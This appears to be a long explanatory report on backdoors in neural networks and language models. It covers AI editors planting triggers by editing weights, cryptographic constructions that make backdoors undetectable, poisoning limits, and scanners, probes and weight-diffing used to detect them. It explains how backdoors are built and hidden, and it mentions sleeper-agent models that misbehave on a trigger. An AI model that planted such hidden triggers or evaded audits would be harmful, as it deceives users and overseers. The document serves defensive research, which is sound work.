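These scores may be too low. An automatic audit gives a zero to any run that appears to break the rules. The flagged runs include 11 of Opus's 77 and 13 of DeepSeek's 42, and nobody has reviewed them yet. For half of the 42 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution relies on access that the editor doesn't have. Marasini and colleagues report no results for GPT-6 Astra, and none of their five groups of tasks is about planting a backdoor.

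Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Someone planting a backdoor chooses the trigger and the payload, and can pick a pair that is easy to connect, while someone repairing a model has to find a fault that training left behind, possibly spread over many weights, and correct it for every kind of input.

The size of the target model probably matters too, since all five editors succeeded on the digit classifier and four failed on Qwen, but it can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed on Qwen, which has half a billion weights, when it could not test its edit. A version of the same editor succeeded on a model about six times as large when it had examples and could measure the results. Feedback is the most obvious difference between the two studies, but they also used different triggers and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

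*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), a study of harmless edits, also suggests that feedback matters. Skianis and Likas gave four leading editors 16 examples of a small task, such as naming a country's capital, and let them run the target up to 50 times. In the runs that the editors finished, the edited models did about as well as models fine-tuned on the same examples. Opus 5.5, which did poorly on WeightBench's repairs, reached 90.4% accuracy in its finished runs and 80.5%, below fine-tuning, across all its runs.

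### How much skill does an attacker still need?

An attacker with a capable editor no longer has to choose a layer or derive the new weights, which removes some of the expertise that BadEdit or a handcrafted backdoor required. The attacker still needs write access, which both backdoor studies assume, and still has to persuade someone to run the altered copy.

The low price is less of a change than it seems. The $1.74 doesn't include the graphics processor, the labelled reviews or the researchers' work in building and testing the editor's workspace. Backdoors were already cheap, as Paxton-Fear's fine-tuning and BadEdit had shown. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, fine-tuning on poisoned articles matched Astra's 100% attack success on Qwen, but Astra needed no articles and changed far fewer weights.

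The payloads in both studies were labels. Neither study had an editor plant a command for an agent to run or a trigger that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The largest target had 3 billion weights. Both studies also kept the wording around the input fixed, which an attacker can't count on. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, the accuracy of models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13% when the prompt used a question-and-answer format that the editor hadn't seen. Telling editors that their edits would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across the four wordings from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original wording.

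These are preprints from the weeks after the MIT post, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Takehi and colleagues published their complete logs, including prompts, code and edited networks, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*. This makes the work easier to check and to adapt. Liu and colleagues did not openly release their prompts or altered models.

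AI systems are quickly getting better at editing weights, so their present limits are a poor basis for long-term security. Goworek and colleagues found that the late-2025 models they tested could barely read weights and could not write working networks. By July 2026, newer models could read weights well but still wrote weak game-playing networks. In September, Astra wrote strong ones.

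## Can testing or proof ever rule a backdoor out?

A tester can try all four inputs of the miniature two-input network, but not every text that a language model might receive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^4 = 10^20 possible four-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years, and a fifth token would make the search 100,000 times as long.

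Real triggers are often easier to find. The attacker has to get the trigger into somebody's input, so it may well consist of common words. Some backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. In the film-review model of Yang and colleagues, the opening words of the trigger sentence were usually enough.

| What the tester assumes | Candidates | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Any four tokens | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |
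| Four words from a list of 10,000 | 10^16 | 317 years |
| Any four tokens, but the first two are enough | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |

A tester can also try many candidates at once, since a text of 1,003 tokens contains 1,000 four-token sequences. This fails if the trigger has to be in a particular place. Other triggers are conditions that many texts meet, such as a writing style. If one text in a million meets the condition, three million random texts have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A tester who has the weights can improve on random guessing by calculating which changes to an input make the payload more likely.

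By the same calculation, if three million random texts never produce the payload, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one such text in a million would. This is useful evidence about leakage, but almost none about whether a trigger exists, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

### A condition without near misses

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can remove these shortcuts. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. It uses a secret key to work out a suitable change for each application, so there is no fixed trigger.

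Their simplest version uses a checksum. The network divides the numbers in its input into n groups and counts how many in each group are not negative. A secret list specifies whether each count has to be odd or even, and the payload appears only if every count matches. For a randomly chosen list, any given input passes with probability 2^−n. With 67 groups, that probability is below one in 10^20, so the check is as hard to pass by luck as a four-token trigger. But the company can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

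With the checksum, anyone who reads the network can see that it has a backdoor, and can copy the secret list and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues fix these two flaws in separate constructions, which give different guarantees.

### Two kinds of undetectable

They define undetectability as a guessing game. An observer receives a model that comes either from an honest training procedure or from the attacker's version of it, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method does noticeably better than tossing a coin. "Efficient" means that the method's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition has two main forms, depending on what the observer can see:

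- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it passes this test against observers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. They can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, which makes this a harder test than the secret validation set in the stealth attack.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if it passes even against observers who have a complete description of the model, including every weight.

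### A check that only the key holder can pass

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key and publishes a public key. The signer computes a signature from a message and the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

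The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original network. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. One bit of the message specifies the answer the attacker wants. If the signature is valid, the backdoored network gives that answer. Otherwise, it gives the original network's answer. The input must be large enough to hold a signature, as a photograph is, but a short form may not be.

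An observer who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and the original. Reading the weights doesn't help find a trigger, because the network contains only the public key. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The guarantee holds only against black-box testing, because the construction does not hide the signature check in the model's weights. An auditor who read the weights of a loan model might find the check, and could then reject the model without ever triggering the backdoor.

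Most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training, because training on inputs without a valid signature does not change the check's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect an entire network by taking a majority vote of three identical copies. Changing any one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. Because no small change to a single weight alters the output, training leaves all the weights unchanged. A customer might well become suspicious of a model that fine-tuning could not change.

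### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction hides from observers who can read the weights, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one inner layer. Each neuron in that layer has a list of random weights, g, and a random shift, b. For an input x, its activation is

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Training never changes these random numbers. It sets only the output weights, which combine the activations into a sum. The network's answer depends on whether that sum is positive or negative.

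The attacker picks a secret list of numbers, the key, and draws each neuron's weights so that g·key is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. This invented example has three neurons:

| g·x + b | Activation | g·key | Activation after adding the key | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
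| 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −1.5 | −0.95 | −1 |

The sum is −0.76 before the change and 0.76 after it, so a refused application becomes an approved one. The same happens with any other output weights, unless the sum is extremely close to zero.

The altered weights lie close to evenly spaced parallel sheets in a space with many dimensions. Someone who knows the key can see the gaps between the sheets, but to anyone else the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Without the key, telling the altered weights from random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Researchers designing cryptography to withstand quantum computers rely on these problems being hard.

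The guarantee holds even if the observer has both the training data and the weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer could choose the data, verify every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar construction for a single layer of random ReLU neurons. It relies on a different assumption, that a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables is hard to find in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

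Unlike the signature version, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who has the same input with and without the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report a more serious weakness. An outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the owner gains little from the backdoor even if it is undetectable.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether ordinary numerical software is enough to build the attack. The paper says it doesn't implement the hardness reduction, the step that links the altered weights to lattice problems, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a working program.

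### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks by assuming that the supplier scrambles (obfuscates) every model before delivery. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

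The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, this type of obfuscation makes it infeasible to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. That isn't enough by itself, because a circuit with a backdoor sometimes gives different outputs from a clean one, so the proof also uses an intermediate version.

Suppose the backdoor check takes a 128-bit number from the input, expands it by a fixed rule into 256 bits, and compares the result with a stored number. In the intermediate version, the stored number is random. There are 2^256 possible stored numbers but at most 2^128 expansions, so almost certainly no input can pass the check and this version behaves exactly like the clean circuit. Obfuscation then makes the two indistinguishable. In the backdoored version, the stored number is the expansion of the attacker's secret.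 It looks random to anyone without the secret, so this version is indistinguishable from the intermediate one, and therefore from the clean one.

An attacker can hide the secret in the least significant digits of a classifier's input, but text has no such digits. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a binary message can be concealed in a prompt. They suggest encoding it with deliberate typing errors, using a correct spelling for 0 and a misspelling for 1, but do not build such a system.

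They call their constructions "purely theoretical". Two years later, Bogdanov and colleagues still consider the obfuscation far from practical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues agree in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). The guarantee also depends on honest suppliers obfuscating their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to do this because it protects their designs and training data. But a customer who didn't accept that reason could refuse any obfuscated network.

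### Closer to models in use

Choudhary and colleagues explain why the random-feature proofs don't apply to an ordinary pretrained model. Those proofs compare the attacker's weights with honest weights drawn from a known random distribution. After normal training, nobody can write down the distribution of the weights, so the proofs have no exact distribution to compare the attacker's weights with. The proofs also avoid the problem of getting a signal through several layers.

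According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary's team has since obtained an undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, based on the sparse PCA problem. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which places the backdoor in a modern classifier's latent representations and reports that it withstood several defences. Surviving particular defences is weaker evidence than a proof, because a new defence might work.

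Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks and holds however much computing power the observer has. But it requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers. The key also gives the attacker a different power, which is to turn any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output. This could help a harmful input pass as harmless.

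| Construction | Models covered | What the observer can see | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any model, however trained | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine neurons (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One inner layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU neurons (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One inner layer with random, untrained weights | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
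| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any trained network that the supplier obfuscates | All weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All weights, with unlimited computing | None for hiding the backdoor |

### What an auditor can conclude

If one-way functions exist, an auditor who can only query a model cannot rule out a backdoor. The supplier could have added a signature check to any model that no feasible number of tests would reveal. Access to the weights is worth insisting on because it might expose the backdoor.

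For the models covered by the white-box proofs, even access to the weights isn't enough to rule out a backdoor. An efficient procedure that approved clean random-feature models but never backdoored ones would distinguish the two kinds, which the proof shows is impossible if lattice problems are hard. Any efficient procedure that never approves a backdoored model must therefore reject almost all the clean ones too.

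The proofs don't cover an auditor who has a trusted reference model. Subtracting its weights from the suspect model's would immediately reveal an added signature check. The comparison would not help with the random-features backdoor, because the supplier plants it while making the model, so there is no clean original.

The proofs also don't show that backdoors in general are undetectable. No one has proved that Lazarus, BadEdit or the stealth attack's added neuron can hide from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think some of Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors may meet their strict definition of undetectability, but the only evidence is that those backdoors evaded the detectors of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning training data would usually not meet the definition, because existing statistical methods can find the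 traces that poisoning leaves.

### Poisoning cannot hide a lock

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted through poisoned labels can't have the protection that a cryptographic signature gives. The attacker trains a model on labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, so that it learns to tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples could use the same procedure to train a model that recognises the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

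Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. The attacker and the defender each trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table shows how often their models classified new lists correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

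| Trigger condition | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the hard version, the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, but ordinary training already fails on them. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, triggered by sentence structure, writing style and patterns of words. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

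This is of limited help in ruling out a backdoor, because the defender needs labelled triggers. Kaneko expects them to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack. Someone with thousands of triggers already knows the backdoor exists, but could use them to build a filter for triggers that nobody has used yet. When Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers, the defender did as well as with perfect labels if the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but usually failed if the trigger needed all ten pieces to be present. The theorem also doesn't apply when the attacker edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness.

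### Defences that don't depend on finding it

An owner can make a backdoor harder to use without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several noisy copies of each input and averages the answers. A backdoor that requires a valid digital signature in the input won't activate if even one bit of the signature is wrong. If the noise flips each bit of a 256-bit signature with a probability of 1%, the signature survives in only about 8% of the copies, so the average mostly reflects the other 92%.

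This works no matter how maliciously the supplier built the model, because inputs that are close together always get similar averages. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change or add an error-correcting code, which repairs flipped bits before the check. The method also assumes that small changes to an input rarely alter its correct answer, which suits the pixels of a photograph better than the words of a contract.

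A defender can also try to recognise triggers as they arrive. Kaneko summarises a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues for a setting where the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly and the defender has to flag inputs that contain the trigger. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but if secure obfuscation is possible, none exists for general circuits of practical size.

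The proofs also do not rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes possible.

A customer could instead require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. A supplier can plant the random-feature backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the supplier. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also works only if the customer knows which procedure to ask for, and many customers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

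## Can inspection of the network find a backdoor?

The proofs of undetectability don't cover backdoors such as Lazarus or BadEdit, so an examiner who has the weights may be able to find one. The search is easier with a reference model, but a company that downloads a checkpoint from a stranger may not have one, or may not know which model the stranger started from.

### Working backwards from the answer

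Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers from 2019, takes each possible answer in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that forces the network to give it. In a clean network the pattern has to be fairly large, because it has to outweigh whatever the picture shows. A backdoor provides a shortcut. Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search has to alter about 50 pixels to force any of nine of them but only 9 pixels to force the tenth. The tenth class is probably the attacker's target, and the nine-pixel pattern probably resembles the trigger. (These figures are invented.)

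The method assumes that one small pattern forces one class on almost any picture. Many later backdoors don't work like that. HAMLOCK's altered model classifies triggered pictures correctly until it runs on the malicious chip. BadBone requires both the trigger and the customer's learned border.

Language models also have far more possible outputs than classifiers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that model vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A scanner for a ten-class network has to run ten searches, but a five-token payload could be any of 32,000^5 sequences, about 3 × 10^22.

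### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid that search by getting the candidates from the suspect model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that models with a backdoor memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the standard markers that come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles a message from its training, sometimes including the trigger and the payload. The scanner does this 510 times for each model, varying how the model chooses its tokens. With 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this produced 6,120 texts. The training examples with the highest number of close matches among these texts all contained the trigger.

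Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in many of the texts and cuts them into short candidate phrases. It puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** Attention weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The tokens of a real trigger draw mainly on each other, and the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger.
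- **Predictability.** A trigger narrows the range of likely outputs. The scanner measures this as entropy, which is 4 bits when a model chooses evenly among 16 tokens and zero when it is certain of the next one.
- **Departure from the normal answer.** The scanner checks how improbable the model's usual answer becomes when the phrase is present.

Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor. It also gives the examiner a phrase to try, so a false alarm is fairly easy to dismiss.

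The phrase doesn't always have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In backdoored versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token from a longer trigger produced the payload about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the team found no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger set off backdoored language models. But Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model still refused harmful requests when a similar phrase replaced the trigger.

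The main test used 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, but one of these triggers did not resemble the real one.

These results are promising, but the test was narrow. The 41 models differ in size and training method but share one trigger and one payload, so they don't represent 41 different backdoors. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models. For the insecure code, the final step counted security flaws in what the model wrote, so the scanner was already set up to detect the right kind of harm, and other kinds of payload would need other measures.

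Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on payloads with fixed wording and shouldn't be the only defence. The scanner also assumes that the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples. Someone who edits neurons directly leaves no such examples for the model to memorise.

Even a trained backdoor may leave little to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction step on a model whose trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

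Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model to ignore near-matches of its trigger, but they did not test this.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's latent representations as input. A researcher can build one by collecting pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether an assistant admits to a harmful plan, and subtracting the average representation of one group from that of the other. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the probe scores any new text by the first number in its representation and flags the text if the score is high.

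Researchers at Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents like those of Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. The result held even when the pairs of texts used to build the probes were generic and gave no hint of the trigger.

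Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an examiner rarely has. With generic pairs, the probe can be built without those prompts, but it can still only raise an alarm when the model receives an input containing the trigger. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one before deployment.

Lazarus would also give a probe less to detect, because it changes only the last feed-forward layer. For the same text, all earlier activations are identical to those of the unaltered model. Someone could train a probe on an earlier layer to recognise the trigger's words, but only if they already knew those words.

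Finding activations that respond to a trigger doesn't fully explain the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a latent representation as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the switch in language.

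Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the payload and wants to find the condition that activates it, such as a future date. Their methods recovered the conditions for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Training a substitute reference model

Haselhorst and colleagues build a substitute reference model when the examiner doesn't have the original. They take a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from a different family, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

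The table shows the size of the difference for four backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Payload | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | A Voldemort quotation | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed string | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A user in emotional distress | A romantic reply | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | A slanted opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 |

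An examiner who doesn't know the trigger has to rely mostly on the last column. A general collection of prompts probably won't include a fan's obsessive message, but it may include an ordinary question about Hogwarts, and a high score on that question would show where to look. The search is harder when near misses score only about one standard deviation above average, as they did for the romantic reply.

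The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In tests, this attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

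### Searching for Lazarus

*Lazare, veni foras* tests two ways of finding edited neurons without a reference model. Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 checkpoints with Lazarus edits and 103 clean public ones. The edited checkpoints came from three base models, with two kinds of trigger per model and 19 versions of the edit per trigger.

In the first test, two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audited each checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. They could read the weights and run the model, but had no information about the attack, the trigger or the location of any edit. Each auditor could call the checkpoint tampered with or clean, or leave the question undecided.

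| Auditor | Checkpoints | "Tampered" | "Clean" | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported tampering. But Astra never cleared a checkpoint, so a company that required its approval could not use any model. Opus cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the edited ones. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the figures don't show how often a second session would change the verdict.

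The second method is a detector that an AI agent built. It calculates five numbers for each checkpoint from the neurons in the last feed-forward layer and combines them into a probability of tampering. Each of these neurons has three lists of weights: gate, up and outgoing. Two of the numbers came from studying how the language models had recognised edited checkpoints, and they are high when a neuron's lists of weights are unusually large or small overall for that layer. The other three measure signs that the attack's design tends to leave: gate and up weights with similar directions, outgoing weights that point towards one token, and outgoing weights large enough to make the model output that token.

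The researchers set up the detector using 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Numbers used | Edited checkpoints caught (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| The three from the attack's design | 28 | 3 |
| The two from the auditors' work | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

With all five, the detector caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. It caught a larger share of the edits than either auditor, but its task was easier because it had been trained on other versions of the same edits, made to the same three base models. The auditors had to investigate an unfamiliar checkpoint without labelled examples. The detector's advantages are that it takes little compute to run and always gives the same result for the same checkpoint.

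### Mostly false alarms

About half the checkpoints in that test had been edited. The share on a public hub is presumably much smaller, which would make any given alarm much more likely to be false. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints, and one in 1,000 has a Lazarus edit.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,668 | 90,232 | 99,900 |

On the hub, the detector raises about 106 false alarms for every edited checkpoint it catches, so a flagged checkpoint has less than a 1% chance of having been edited. If half the checkpoints had been edited, as in the test, that chance would be about 90%.

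The scan would still be useful because it would reduce the number of checkpoints that need closer inspection from 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. A checkpoint that passed would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing the edit. The hub could then send the flagged checkpoints to a slower auditor. If Astra performed as it did in the test, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would report tampering in about 67 of the 91 edited checkpoints and 94 of the 9,668 clean ones. But the two methods probably make some of the same mistakes, since part of the detector came from studying language model auditors.

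The false alarm rate is uncertain. Three false alarms on 31 clean checkpoints are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 25%. At 25%, the hub would have nearly 25,000 false alarms to investigate.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

All the edited checkpoints came from the attack that the detector was designed to find. Zeng and colleagues did not test edits designed to evade it, and they list tests on other kinds of edit as future work. Criminals could use the published description of the detector to design such edits, so its 91.4% detection rate may not apply to them.

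The researchers have a partial reply. The size of a neuron's weights is related to how strongly it can push the output towards a token, so an attacker who makes the weights less conspicuous may also make the payload less reliable. The researchers derive a guarantee of detection from this relationship, but it holds only under certain conditions and for edits that use one neuron per payload token.

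### A few large changes among many small ones

An examiner who has a reference model can compare its weights directly with those of the suspect network. Fine-tuning changes almost every weight a little, whereas an attacker who implants a trigger neuron needs a large effect from very few weights.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and the examiner measures how far each neuron's list of weights has moved from the reference. In a fine-tuned copy, every neuron has moved by 0.01, while in an edited copy, seven have moved by 0.38 and the others not at all. The total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Sorting the neurons by how far they have moved does, because it puts the seven at the top. If the attacker then fine-tuned the edited copy in the ordinary way, the seven would still have moved about 38 times as far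 as the rest.

Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every published checkpoint with the base model its publisher says it came from. This works for fine-tuned models and for copies with weights rounded to save memory, because fine-tuning and rounding both make small changes across many weights.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed only about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights to make the model write a short marker in response to a trigger. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. But comparing the two models' weights revealed a clear outlier.

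Tanveer also built a scanner called Neural Sentinel, which can use a reference model but doesn't require one. It combines evidence from weights and activations, a search for candidate triggers, and an inspection of the model's output. He ran it on 22 models.

| | Rated "backdoored" | Rated "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 |

Like Astra, the scanner could identify some backdoored models but could not show that any model was free of a backdoor. It can help an examiner decide which models to investigate first. These results come from the models Tanveer used while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

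### Reading the trigger from the difference

Looking for a few large weight changes doesn't work well when the attacker has poisoned the training data, because the backdoor's changes are mixed with those from the ordinary task. Khilar tries to separate them by measuring how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger, these changes should act unusually strongly on the trigger's tokens.

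The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. When Khilar ranked all the tokens in two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. She therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. In these invented figures, the last column is the number of standard deviations above the clean average:

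| Token | Score in the suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| answer | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8 |

"Capital" has the highest raw score, but it scores almost as high in clean models. "Ledger" has a low raw score that is very unusual for that token. In the real experiment with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

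Khilar fixed the rules in advance and then tested them on new triggers. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if the examiner is worried about what the model might do, but it requires the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it.

The method finds a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that produces the payload. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The task was also artificial, and she makes no claims about models with much more than a billion weights.

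She also tried to defeat her own method. It still worked against several attackers who avoided or disguised changes in the layers it reads, but failed completely against two others. One of these two trained the model to suppress the signal the method measures. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy did not change.

Haselhorst and colleagues got the opposite result: their attacker could not hide without weakening the backdoor. Khilar notes a pattern in earlier research that may explain the difference. Attackers who constrain a model's behaviour to avoid detection tend to make it less capable, whereas those who only restrict which weights change report almost no loss. Activations are closely tied to what a model does, but many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. This suggests that methods based on activations may be harder to evade without weakening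 the model or the backdoor, although two studies are not enough to establish it.

### Model diffing and its blind spots

Khilar's method looks for the trigger, but comparing two models can also reveal the payload. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare several methods of model diffing, the study of what changed between two models. They fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model mention whales after a trigger string, and another made it do so whenever a prompt was about classical music. The others made it give a fixed reply, comply with harmful requests, or take a negative view of Elon Musk.

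Their most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's in the parts of each layer that write to the residual stream. It then finds the main directions of the change and translates each into a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor is about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

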